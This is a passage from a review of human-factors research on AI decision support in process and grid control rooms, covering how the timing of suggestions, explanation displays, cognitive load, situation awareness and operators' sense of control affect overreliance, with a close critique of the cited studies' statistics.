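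One compromise is to delay the suggestion for a fixed period. For 95 percent of the operators in this example to finish in time, they need to see the suggestion with at least 7.3 minutes left. That gives them about 1.7 minutes to look at the trends first, and perhaps longer if the early look makes checking quicker. When operators have only 12 seconds, as in the fast version of the methanol tank, any delay would be unwise. The software could also recommend a holding action immediately, such as reducing pump power, and delay only the diagnosis.

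Operators could also call up the suggestion when they want it, an option Swaroop and colleagues mention but did not test. This would save time for operators who already know the answer, but it would do little for those who are confident and wrong, because they may never ask.

Swaroop and colleagues also explored tailoring the order to the person. They split participants in half by how often they copied bad advice. Among those who copied more, showing the advice second raised scores on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55 to 70 percent. The other half did about as well with either order and were faster with advice first. These results come from the group that received a random mix of formats, so the gain was measured in only about two dozen people.

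People's tendency to overrely was fairly stable within the 20 minutes, which is encouraging for a system that adapts to its user. But participants saw dozens of puzzles, and the AI's answer was wrong or second-best on 40 percent of them. An operator may see only a few wrong suggestions in a year, which is too few to judge reliably who tends to overrely, though a simulator could supply more cases.

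### How much explanation to show

An explanation can help an operator spot a bad suggestion, but it also takes time to read. Tatasciore and Loft tested both effects together in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (2024). Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice, with either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. The researchers also varied the display's transparency, or how much it showed of the reasoning behind the advice.

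*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this task in which a map shows two vehicles. The better one depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. Conditions such as rain can change a vehicle's scores on these measures. With low transparency, the display shows how much weight the software gives to each measure. With high transparency, it also shows which vehicle the software rates better on each measure, with bar graphs of how it calculated the scores. If the software has overlooked the rain, the rain symbol appears on the map but not in the graph.

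Tatasciore and Loft found that people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload when they had 12 seconds to respond. Salatino and colleagues report that people also detected fewer of the software's errors. More explanation improved accuracy and increased trust in the system, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure. Designers therefore cannot count on a fuller explanation to make up for giving operators less time to respond.

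Letting people choose how much explanation they see did not improve accuracy either. In two experiments, the first with 73 students, Tatasciore and colleagues found that participants chose the fuller display on 41 percent of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult. The fuller display made decisions faster but no more accurate in these experiments, although the team's pooled analysis of its studies found improvements in both speed and accuracy.

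Faster decisions are not always a good sign, because people may be checking the advice less. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that people checked the advice less when they had more explanation, and counts this as a benefit. It is one when the advice is right, but Tatasciore and colleagues note that more explanation can make people more inclined to agree, and that in some studies it left their ability to reject wrong advice unchanged or made it worse.

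In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) used the vehicle task to test whether people do better with information but no recommendation. With recommendations, people made faster and more accurate decisions but were worse at telling whether the displayed information was correct. Without recommendations, they seemed to examine the information more closely, but contrary to the researchers' prediction, extra information improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it.

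In a control room, a recommendation could make an operator less likely to notice a faulty sensor, even if it improves decisions on average. When time is short, the most useful explanation is probably the one or two readings that would prove the suggestion wrong. For example, the screen for a methanol tank could show the nitrogen flow and valve position next to the suggestion "switch to backup". If nitrogen is flowing normally, the operator can see at once that the supply has not failed.

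### From students and online volunteers to trained operators

Swaroop et al. and Hua et al. recruited members of the public online, and Tatasciore et al. used students. A trained operator who recognises a fault should reach an assessment sooner than these participants did, so showing advice only after that assessment should cause less delay.

Other differences probably make operators more vulnerable than the volunteers. In the vehicle experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, the software recommended the wrong vehicle on 20 percent of missions, and participants learned after every mission whether it had been right. An operator may go months without a wrong suggestion and may never learn whether a suggestion they accepted was correct. *Automated decision aids*, which modelled people's choices and response times, found that people treated unreliable aids as advisers but incorporated the advice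 of highly reliable aids directly into their decisions, a habit that a reliable industrial tool could encourage.

Experience does not always make people better at checking. Hua and colleagues cite research in which people who match faces for a living did no better than beginners, although highly trained examiners did. Swaroop and colleagues cite evidence that experts may behave like online participants, but say that nobody knows whether this holds under time pressure.

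Salatino and colleagues tested professionals, 36 military cadets and officers who had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks. They expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI. The only significant effect they report on the decisions is that of scenario type. Participants said they felt less responsible under time pressure. The researchers take this as support for their idea about overreliance, but a rating of responsibility does not measure whether someone accepts wrong advice.

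Control-room research has not filled the gap. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, examined 25 recent studies in detail and found that only 11 involved users in the assessment. Rieger and Manzey (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, found that people using an aid in a medical search task searched less of the image under time pressure. The general finding that people check less when they have less time probably applies to operators too, but the exact seconds and percentages almost certainly do not.

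### GridOptions and the choice between several plans

GridOptions, TenneT's tool for rerouting power around overloaded (congested) lines on the Dutch grid, gives operators evidence for and against several plans instead of recommending one. Before GridOptions, operators had to come up with the plans themselves, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-Abadi et al., 2025). Operators can often relieve congestion by changing the connections inside substations. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that GridOptions showed even simple plans of this kind could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20 percent.

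The software searches for plans that do well on several measures and differ from one another. An operator opens a table for the default plan, finds the congested hours, and checks which lines are overloaded and by how much. The operator then adds the proposed plans to the table, compares their effects, and opens a drawing of the substation to see which switches to change. Operators make all the decisions and carry out the switching.

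Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, argue that giving operators several plans to choose from reduces overreliance and unjustified rejection. This is plausible, because an operator who has to choose has a reason to look at the evidence. However, all the plans come from the same software and forecast. If the forecast is wrong, every plan could be wrong for the same reason, and comparing them might not reveal the error.

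Viebahn and colleagues evaluated the tool with its eight users, all senior operators. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed a task, and four needed no help. The average score was 90 out of 100 for performance and 69 for trust. Three operators then did larger tasks, and rated the tool's usability at 92 and their workload at zero.

All three operators gave that rating, on a questionnaire covering mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. The researchers chose two of them because they had done excellently in the first round, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings, and the third because that operator had done less well. The tasks involved looking for next-day congestion, with no emergency to deal with.

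The rating suggests that experienced users found the tool easy in calm conditions. It does not show that GridOptions reduces workload, because nobody rated the same work without it. The researchers present their results as a baseline for future versions, but no later version could improve on a workload of zero.

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation also included no wrong or poor suggestions and no stressful condition. It therefore did not test their argument about overreliance. The performance score shows that operators could navigate the tool, but it does not measure whether they could recognise a bad plan.

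### Why the choice narrows to one plan

GridOptions works up to 24 hours ahead. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) considered how a similar tool should work over longer and shorter periods. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, operators thought aloud as they worked. Their approach depended on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. Koster and colleagues used these differences to design three interaction patterns.

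| When | Uncertainty | What the operator does | What the AI does | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead | High | Compares forecasts and looks for patterns | Tests plans under different forecasts | Groups of plans for different situations |
| Intraday | Medium | Weighs cost and risk, refines plans | Calculates further steps around the operator's choices | A set of plans to apply in stages |
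| Real time | Low | Narrows the problem and chooses | Searches quickly within the operator's limits | One plan to carry out |

In one day-ahead example, four weather forecasts predict congestion but disagree about where and how badly. The operator asks the AI for plans for two of the forecasts, then has it test each plan against the other forecast. A plan that works for both is more useful than one that is slightly better for a single forecast. There is still plenty of time, so the operator waits before carrying out the plan and watches how well it holds up.

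In the intraday example, the operator notices that most of the effective plans use the same setup at one substation. The operator fixes that setup and asks the AI what to change at a second substation, then repeats the process for any congestion that remains. This produces a set of steps that the operator can apply as the situation becomes clearer. The AI keeps recalculating with new forecasts and alerts the operator if the plan stops working well.

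The real-time example starts with an unexpected failure on the grid. The operator reviews plans the software has already calculated for the loss of one component, then asks for a quick check with current data that also allows for a second loss. To save time, the operator can limit the search to one region. The AI shows the results with their advantages and disadvantages, so the screen may still show several options for a short time, but the operator needs to choose a single plan.

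This is partly because alternative plans stop being useful. A day ahead, a second plan is useful because the weather may differ from the forecast. Once a line has failed, the operator knows which problem to solve, and a plan for another forecast doesn't help.

Comparing plans also takes time that the operator no longer has. If reading and comparing takes 40 seconds per plan, five plans take more than three minutes. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an assistant that produces recommendations in less than a second and leaves the final choice to the operator. Nearly all the delay then comes from the operator's evaluation, which faster software would not shorten.

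The pattern is harder to apply to process plants, where time pressure and uncertainty can both be high. At Milford Haven, operators had only seconds to deal with each alarm and did not know that a valve was closed. A single plan based on the wrong diagnosis would have been dangerous. In that situation, the system should probably recommend one action that is safe under all the likely causes, such as slowing the process or shutting it down.

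Koster and colleagues have not tested their three patterns, and changing the display could cause problems. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, under time pressure, people who got a random mix of advice formats scored 0.65, against 0.72 with advice first and 0.75 with advice second. There was no significant difference in the second experiment. A display that changes by a clear rule should be easier to learn than a random one, but operators would still need to practise with it before an emergency.

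The prototype by Koster and colleagues keeps the layout constant, with one timeline from the present to 48 hours ahead. Operators can pin a plan below the congestion it is meant to relieve and follow its effect as the event gets closer. In an emergency, they would then have a familiar screen and possibly a plan they had examined when they had more time.

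## Measuring cognitive load and stress

Simpler displays and well-timed suggestions should reduce operators' cognitive load, but researchers can't observe load directly. They estimate it from what people report, how their bodies react, and how well they answer questions while they work. These measures often disagree, and each can change for reasons unrelated to load. An experiment on the simulated formaldehyde plant used most of them on the same people, and the researchers reached different conclusions across several papers.

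### The formaldehyde plant experiment

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with four groups of volunteers, who had a mean age of 25 and received 30 to 45 minutes of training. Group 1 had paper procedures and a plain white alarm list. Group 2 had paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority. Group 3 had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures, and group 4 had these plus AI suggestions. Most of the results on load come from comparing groups 3 and 4, which differed only in the AI suggestions.

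The support system has two parts. The first is a probabilistic model that finds the fault, using the conflict measure described earlier, and then compares the possible actions. For each action a, it calculates an expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

Here h is a possible outcome, such as the tank imploding. P(h | e) is the probability of that outcome given the readings e, and U is its value, which is negative if the outcome costs money. The model recommends the action with the highest total. Suppose an implosion costs $1 million, and its probability is 20 percent if the operator does nothing and 1 percent if the operator sets the nitrogen flow by hand. The expected loss drops from $200,000 to $10,000, so the model recommends manual control. (The probabilities are invented.)

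The model works with ranges because exact values would make it too slow. In the first scenario, it recommends a nitrogen flow of between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The second part of the system, a controller that learned by trial and error, then picks 5.6. The system shows that value only if it lies inside the model's range. This check stops the learned controller from recommending an extreme value, but it can't catch a wrong diagnosis, because the range would then be wrong too.

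A box on the screen showed participants in group 4 the fault, its likely consequences and a short list of steps. A button blinked whenever the suggestion changed, and participants pressed it before following the new advice.

| Scenario | What fails | What the participant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic pressure control in the methanol tank | Switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow |
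| 2 | Main nitrogen supply | Switch to the backup and reduce pump power while it starts |
| 3 | Cooling-water control in the heat recovery section | Try to adjust the water, call the supervisor, then keep the reactor from overheating until a field operator makes the repair |

Each scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes, and the third included a flood of alarms. All participants did the scenarios in the same order, so they were most practised and probably most tired when they reached the hardest one. This makes it difficult to say how much of the difference between scenarios comes from task difficulty.

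### Response times

Load scores mean little without performance data, because a person who has given up may also report a low load. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the average times of 21 people with AI suggestions and 21 without. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

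| | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First control action, scenario 1 | 276 s | 107 s | below 0.01 |
| First control action, scenario 2 | 267 s | 63 s | below 0.01 |
| First control action, scenario 3 | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| "Response time", scenario 1 | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| "Response time", scenario 2 | 361 s | 155 s | below 0.01 |
| "Response time", scenario 3 | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

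People with AI suggestions acted much sooner in the first two scenarios, but in scenario 1 the difference in the time taken to set the valve correctly was not significant. Some of the gain probably came from earlier warning, because the AI could report a fault before the alarm sounded, while the comparison group had to wait for the alarm. An earlier alarm without AI might have saved some of the same time.

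The last row of the table may show that participants with AI suggestions did worse, not better. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) defines this figure in scenario 3 as a survival time, meaning how long the participant kept the reactor under control. If the 2024 paper used the same definition, participants with AI suggestions lost control 108 seconds earlier on average. The difference was not significant, but it is not evidence of a faster response.

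Amazu and colleagues also analysed the simulator's records. In the first two scenarios, the AI group recovered from the fault faster and had fewer alarms. In the third, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. The paper describes recovery times as lower "across all scenarios", although the researchers did not calculate a recovery time for the third. The share of participants who failed did not differ significantly between groups in any scenario.

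Colouring the alarms by priority made a significant difference to failures in scenario 3, the only scenario with an alarm flood (p = 0.034, group 1 against group 2). This was one of many comparisons, so the result warrants some caution. Still, the evidence in that scenario is better for coloured alarms than for the AI, and coloured alarms are much cheaper.

### NASA-TLX: asking people how hard the work was

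The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how well they performed, effort and frustration. In this experiment the ratings ran from 1 to 7, and the overall score was their average.

The questionnaire is cheap, and it records how the work felt, which no sensor can do. But changes in individual ratings can cancel out in the average. If a tool cuts mental demand from 6 to 3 but raises frustration from 2 to 5, the average stays the same. Physical demand counts for a sixth of the score, even though it hardly matters at a desk. People also rate from memory, and an operator who never noticed a fault may honestly report an easy shift.

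Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference in the total score (p = 0.59) or in mental demand, time pressure or effort. People with AI suggestions reported less frustration (p = 0.04 on one test and 0.02 on another). However, the researchers compared seven scores, the six ratings and the total. If the seven were independent and the AI had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 30 percent. A common correction for multiple comparisons would require p to be below 0.007.

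The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that the system can reduce cognitive workload. Its discussion cites the frustration score and a lower heart rate as evidence, but these results do not show that load fell. Frustration is one part of the questionnaire and is closer to stress than to load.

The experiment also does not rule out an effect of the AI on load. With 23 people in one group and 25 in the other, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was large, around 0.8 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a moderate reduction in load.

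### Heart rate and skin conductance: looking for stress

Heart rate rises with stress, but also with movement, coffee and talking. It varies so much between people that a difference between two small groups can easily come from who was in them rather than from stress. Skin conductance measures sweat, which increases with emotional arousal. It reacts within seconds but can't distinguish fear from excitement, and it changes with the temperature of the room and the fit of the sensor.

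The 2024 paper compared raw heart rates from smartwatches worn by 31 of the participants. The group with AI suggestions had a lower average heart rate, with p = 0.05 on one test and 0.09 on another. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that decision support could reduce stress, but acknowledge that they did not account for individual differences.

In a later analysis, *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) compared the pulse of 21 participants who had AI suggestions with that of 20 who did not. After they adjusted for each person's baseline pulse, the difference between the groups was no longer close to significant (p = 0.148). Baseline pulse explained most of the variation.

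The 2025 paper also lists "adjusted" average heart rates that are seven to nine beats a minute lower with AI, but these are inconsistent with its statistical test. Given the variation the paper reports, an adjusted gap of eight beats would have been overwhelmingly significant. The test implies a gap of perhaps two beats, so the listed averages probably still include a difference that existed before the scenarios began. Taken alone, the averages suggest a much larger reduction in stress than the data support.

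Skin conductance showed no significant difference in any scenario. Compared with readings taken during breaks, it was lower with AI in the first two scenarios (0.85 against 1.4, and 1.0 against 1.4) and higher in the third (1.35 against 1.1). With p-values between 0.29 and 0.47, these differences could well be due to chance, so they are not good evidence of calm in the easy scenarios and stress in the hard one.

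### Pupil size: the strongest result for lower load

Pupils widen slightly within a second or so when people think hard, and few other bodily measures respond to mental effort that quickly. Pupils also widen with emotion and react far more strongly to light than to mental effort, so looking from a dark part of the screen to a bright one can change their size more than a difficult diagnosis does.

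Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared pupil size during the first critical alarm, adjusted for its size before the alarm. Pupils were smaller in the group with AI suggestions (p = 0.003). This is the best evidence from the whole experiment that the AI reduced cognitive load, and the paper calls it strong. There are several reasons to consider it weaker than that:

- Each person contributed up to three readings, one per scenario, and the analysis treated them as if they came from different people. In the worst case, where a person's three readings carry no more information than one, p would be about 0.09.
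- The numbers in the analysis fit roughly 30 people with complete data, not 41. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment data*, note that the first 20 participants have no eye-tracking recordings.
- The period before the alarm was not a clean baseline. The fault began 60 seconds into the scenario, so some people may already have been reading the AI's suggestion.
- Some participants fixed the fault before any alarm sounded. They would have had no alarm period to measure, and they may have been the people whom the AI helped most.
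- The AI group spent much of the alarm period looking at the suggestion box. If that box was brighter than the rest of the screen, their pupils would have shrunk anyway.

The last problem is the easiest to solve. Researchers could show the comparison group a box of the same size and brightness with neutral text in it.

According to the abstract, the benefit appeared particularly in complex scenarios, but the paper's test for an interaction between group and scenario found no sign of this (p = 0.849). Pupils were smaller with AI by a broadly similar amount in all three scenarios, including the third, where AI suggestions brought hardly any measurable improvement in performance.

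### Situation awareness during and after the task

Low cognitive load is a benefit only if operators still know what the plant is doing. The researchers' two measures of situation awareness gave different results.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate themselves after the task. It has ten ratings, which combine into one score:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

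Demand covers how complex and changeable the situation seemed, and supply covers how much attention the person had available. The score is understanding plus supply minus demand, so it can go up when understanding goes down. Suppose someone working without AI scores 15 for understanding, 18 for supply and 12 for demand, which gives 21. With AI, supply stays the same, understanding drops to 13 and demand drops to 8. The total rises to 23 because the situation seemed easier, even though the person understood less of it. People also can't rate their awareness of something they missed.

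In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), people answer questions while they work, with the screens still in view. In its usual form, which comes from research on air traffic control, the person first signals that they are ready for a question. A long delay before that signal suggests a high load, and a slow answer suggests that the person had to look for the information. The questions add work, and they can show the person which information is important.

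The formaldehyde experiment used a different version, in which participants answered aloud and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5. On this measure, participants with AI suggestions had significantly lower situation awareness (p < 0.01), but none of the ten SART ratings differed significantly.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the system, while those who worked through the procedures came to understand the plant better. This is plausible, and the AI group opened fewer procedures in the first scenario. But Amazu and colleagues list the questions, which differed between the two groups.

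| Stage | Question without AI | Question with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Which of two alarms needs checking first, and why? | What is the AI system's message about? |
| Planning | Why did the alarm sound, and what will you do? | What was the suggestion, and was it clear what to do and why? |
| Intervention | What will now change in the plant, and why? | The same |

Amazu and colleagues also report that the other groups answered the questions at around the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, while the AI group answered right after specific actions. The scorers almost certainly knew who had the AI, since two of the three questions mentioned it.

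The monitoring scores therefore can't show that one group knew more about the plant. The intervention question was worded the same for both groups, so it is a fairer comparison, and the AI group scored significantly lower on it as well. That is reasonable evidence that people who followed the AI's steps were less able to explain what their action would do. An operator who is less able to explain this would struggle to notice that the action was not working. The size of the loss is hard to estimate because of the differences in timing and the scoring.

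### Did awareness go up or down?

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) report in the abstract and conclusion of *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that the system increased situation awareness. This seems to contradict Mietkiewicz and colleagues, who report a decrease.

The two papers disagree despite having the same participants and measures. Both compare 23 people without AI and 25 with it on the same plant, in the same three scenarios, using SPAM, SART and NASA-TLX. Abbas and colleagues give the total as 47, although the two groups add up to 48. The other paper uses different group names, but one of its tables still has the original labels, groups 3 and 4.

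The paper by Abbas and colleagues contradicts itself on situation awareness. Its results section reports lower SPAM and SART scores with AI and describes situation awareness as "effectively lower", and its discussion repeats this. Only the abstract and conclusion report an increase, which the comparison between the groups does not support. Apart from the abstract's claim, the two papers agree.

The increase may refer to a pattern within the AI group, where people who stayed closer to the AI's recommended values had higher SPAM scores. Abbas and colleagues interpret this as better awareness among those who followed the system. However, two of the three questions were about the AI's message, so the correlation may show only that people who followed the AI had read its message.

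The paper correctly reports that average NASA-TLX workload scores were lower with AI, but it gives no significance test for the difference. The other paper's test, on what appear to be the same people, found no significant difference (p = 0.59).

Eye-tracking maps in the same paper confirm that people used the AI in different ways and that some looked only at the procedure. The group averages therefore estimate the effect of offering AI suggestions, which a site would want to know before buying a system. They are less informative about the effect of following the advice.

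### Evidence from nuclear and grid control rooms

Most of the volunteers at the formaldehyde plant were students, and studies from other industries only partly fill the gap. In 2012, Hsieh and colleagues tested a system that helps nuclear operators find the right procedure for an abnormal event. According to Abbas and colleagues, it reduced errors and decision time by 25 percent each and lowered mental workload. The workload result is better than that of the formaldehyde experiment, but the participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators. The study did not measure situation awareness, so it could not have detected a reduction in awareness like the one at the formaldehyde plant.

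Kang and Lee (2022) developed a system for the first minutes of a nuclear emergency and reported that it cut the number of tasks by 95 percent. The number of tasks does not measure load, because an operator who is spared 19 routine checks but left with one difficult diagnosis may be under just as much strain.

Studies of working operators are smaller or address a different question. The three TenneT operators rated their workload with GridOptions at zero, but in calm conditions and with no comparison. At Halden, a Norwegian research centre with a nuclear control room simulator, Braarud and colleagues tried to classify operators' workload from speech, alarms and how operators used the system. Amazu and colleagues report that the best methods were right 61 percent of the time on data from whole crews, and about 72 percent when trained on a single operator.

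Records of this kind are attractive because operators don't have to wear anything or answer questions. But an accuracy of 72 percent is too low to rely on alone when judging whether an operator can cope, particularly if guessing would be right half the time. Training on one person improved the results, which also suggests that people show load in different ways. A site might therefore have to collect data on each operator, which raises questions about surveillance at work.

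Counts of clicks and alarms can also be interpreted in conflicting ways. Amazu and colleagues treat a high number of acknowledged alarms as good alarm management in one comparison and as a possible sign of poor awareness elsewhere. Both interpretations are reasonable, so a site should decide what a count means before it looks at the results.

Abbas and colleagues use the simulator's records to predict who will fail. Their model was 95.8 percent accurate in scenario 3, and they propose that it could trigger help or offer to automate the response. The paper describes no test on people outside the data used to build the model, so accuracy may be much lower for a new operator. Predicting failure also doesn't identify its cause, which could be overload, a wrong diagnosis or inattention, and each of these needs a different kind of help.

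None of these studies measured both cognitive load and awareness in the same working operators, under time pressure, with and without AI suggestions. Site managers who want to know how a tool affects their operators will have to run that comparison themselves.

### A set of measures for a site trial

Few sites can spare 50 operators for an experiment, but about ten are enough if each works both with and without AI suggestions. That gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between a person's two scores. A trial with two separate groups would need about 52 people for the same chance. Half of the operators should start with the AI and half without it, and the scenarios should be equally hard but not identical, so that nobody can repeat a remembered answer.

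The site should choose one main measure of load before the trial starts. Otherwise, with six ratings and measurements of both pupils, pulse and sweat to choose from, at least one will probably look significant by chance.

| Measure | How to use it | What a good result would justify saying |
|---|---|---|
| Right action within the response window | Count failures as well as average times | Operators handle these faults in time more often |
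| NASA-TLX | Collect it right after each scenario; report mental demand and time pressure as well as the total | Operators find the work less demanding |
| Delay before accepting a SPAM question | Ask at the same points in both conditions | Operators have more attention to spare |
| SPAM answers | Ask the same questions about the plant; hide from the scorer who had the AI | Operators understand the plant as well as they did before |
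| Pupil size | Keep lighting and screen brightness the same | The body's response fits a fall in reported load |
| Heart rate and skin conductance | Take a baseline before the AI is switched on | Operators show fewer bodily signs of stress |

The first four measures are worth the effort at almost any site. Pupil size is useful in a simulator with controlled lighting and nearly useless elsewhere. Heart rate and skin conductance are optional, and neither should count as evidence about cognitive load. SART adds little because its total score mixes situation awareness with load.

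A non-significant SPAM result would not show that awareness is unharmed, since a small trial can miss a real loss. The site should decide in advance how large a drop it would accept, then check that the data rule out a larger one.

If operators respond faster but report the same load, as at the formaldehyde plant, the site can claim that the tool speeds up responses to the faults it tested, but this doesn't justify giving operators more equipment to watch. If load falls and SPAM scores do not, the site can reasonably consider adding duties, provided it repeats the trial with them included. If load and SPAM scores both fall, operators are probably saving effort by leaving some of their thinking to the tool. That may be acceptable for a fault where the suggestion is reliable and the action is easy to undo. For other faults, the site should require operators to check a key reading before they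 act, and then measure response times again.

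## Measuring whether operators are still in control

An operator can respond quickly and with low cognitive load either by accepting every suggestion without looking or by checking each one and finding it right, so response speed and cognitive load do not show who is controlling the plant. To tell the two cases apart, a site has to measure felt control (the sense of agency) separately from actual control (effective agency). Most of the experiments concern felt control, and several show that it easily diverges from actual control.

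### Ratings and intentional binding

The simplest way to measure felt control is to ask people, after a task, to rate how much control they had, or how far they caused the result, on a scale such as 1 to 7. These ratings are easy to collect, but people may base them partly on how things turned out. *Forced Yet Free* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback about success or failure changed people's judgements of agency, although their actions had been nearly identical. An operator whose plant has just recovered may therefore report more control than one who took the same actions but whose plant did not recover.

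Psychologists have looked for a measure that depends less on such reflection. The most common one is intentional binding: people judge the gap between their own action and its effect to be shorter than it is. Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012), in *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, describe the original experiment by Patrick Haggard's team. Participants pressed a key, heard a tone 250 milliseconds (ms) later, and judged the time of each event from a rotating clock hand. They placed the keypress 15 ms too late and the tone 46 ms too early, compared with their judgements of each event alone. The gap they perceived was:

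250 − 15 − 46 = 189 ms

When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, the errors went the other way. Participants placed the movement 27 ms too early and the tone 31 ms too late, so the perceived gap grew to 308 ms. Many researchers concluded that a shortened gap is a sign that people feel they caused the outcome. Most newer studies leave out the clock and ask people to estimate the gap or reproduce it by holding down a key.

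Binding is awkward to use as a measure in a control room. Researchers have found it over gaps of up to about four seconds between an action and its effect, but the backup nitrogen supply for the methanol tank takes two minutes to start. A trial would have to use a quicker effect, such as a confirmation light, and the result would be weak evidence of whether the operator feels in control of the tank.

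### How automation changes felt control

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tried both measures in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, watched an aircraft follow its route. When another aircraft got in the way, the heading had to change. The software always detected the conflict, and the researchers varied how much of the remaining work it did.

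| Level of automation | What the software did | What the participant did |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Nothing further | Chose a heading, dialled it in, pressed a button to engage it |
| Second | Chose the heading | Dialled it in and engaged it |
| Third | Chose the heading and dialled it in | Engaged it |
| Full | Everything | Watched |

A message then showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated how long the message had taken to appear, and after every nine trials they rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. With each step up in automation, their time estimates grew longer and their ratings fell. The middle levels resemble accepting a recommended action, so an operator who only confirms a suggestion will probably feel less that they caused the action than one who worked out the response.

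Berberian and colleagues also found that the two measures correlated strongly within each person (−0.84 on average), and they take this as support for binding as a measure of agency. The support is weaker than it looks because each person contributed only four pairs of numbers, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly over four levels. Automation had no significant effect on the estimates at the shortest delay, 0.75 seconds.

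In the flight simulator, people who did less felt they had caused less, which was accurate. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found conditions in which this match breaks down. Sixty young adults, 30 in each of two experiments, used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving target. The software reduced their errors by a fixed share, a:

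error on screen = (1 − a) × joystick error

At 90 percent automation, a participant who was 100 pixels off target saw a cursor only 10 pixels off. Participants did not know about the automation, and after each trial they rated how much control they had over the cursor.

| Share of the error removed | Rated control, compared with no help |
|---|---|
| 33% | Higher |
| 66%, 80%, 85% and 90% | No significant difference |
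| 95% and 100% | Lower |

When the software cut people's errors by nine-tenths, they felt about as much in control as people with no help. Participants rated their own performance higher at every level of help than without it, which suggests they took some of the credit for the software's work. The abstract describes felt control as rising until automation passed 90 percent, but felt control was significantly higher than under manual operation only at the 33 percent level. Telling people about the help may not remove the effect, since Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment in which assistance raised felt control even when participants knew about it.

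Ueda and colleagues suggest that leaving operators a small contribution may be enough to maintain their sense of agency while improving performance the most. This is a fair reading of the ratings but risky design advice, because an operator who has a tenth of the control and feels in charge has little reason to suspect how badly things would go without the software.

Announcing what the system will do next is a more honest way to keep operators involved. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested such messages in two experiments with an aircraft supervision task. The messages improved performance and made people more willing to accept the system's actions, and the researchers conclude that this approach can maintain a strong sense of control. An earlier experiment by Berberian and colleagues gives some reason for caution. Participants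 shared control of a robot in a simple video game, and showing them the automation's intended action did not change how much control they felt. That feeling depended on their share of the authority, which ranged from 30 to 70 percent, and on how well the task went.

Announcements are still useful in a system that acts unless someone vetoes it, because operators cannot object in advance to an action they don't know about. But the greater acceptance that Le Goff and colleagues found is an improvement only when the system is right.

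### Felt control when the operator is busy

Operators often have to respond to a suggestion while keeping several other things in mind. Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021) simulated this in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction* with 180 participants recruited through a university mailing list. Participants memorised two or eight letters, then reproduced the length of the gap between a keypress and a tone. One group pressed the key whenever they liked, another pressed it after a warning from the computer, and for the third the computer triggered the tone itself.

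People who chose their own moment underestimated the gap by 29 ms on average. Those who acted on a warning overestimated it by 31 ms, and those who left it to the computer by 84 ms. The number of letters mattered only in the warning group, where the average overestimate rose from 2 ms with two letters to 61 ms with eight. *Human-machine sense of agency* (2021), a journal article by the same researchers, used shorter delays and reports that binding was greatest with less automation and a lower workload.

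The group that acted on a warning is the closest of the three to an operator who follows an AI prompt. Prompted operators may plausibly feel less agency when they are busy, but this experiment measured only judgements of time. Holding eight letters in memory could disturb those judgements without changing how much control anyone feels.

Zanatto and colleagues also recommend that systems give users information roughly two seconds before they have to act. Their experiment does not support this, because it varied the time between the keypress and the tone, not the time between the warning and the keypress. Two seconds would also be far too short for an operator to check a diagnosis.

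### Does binding measure agency at all?

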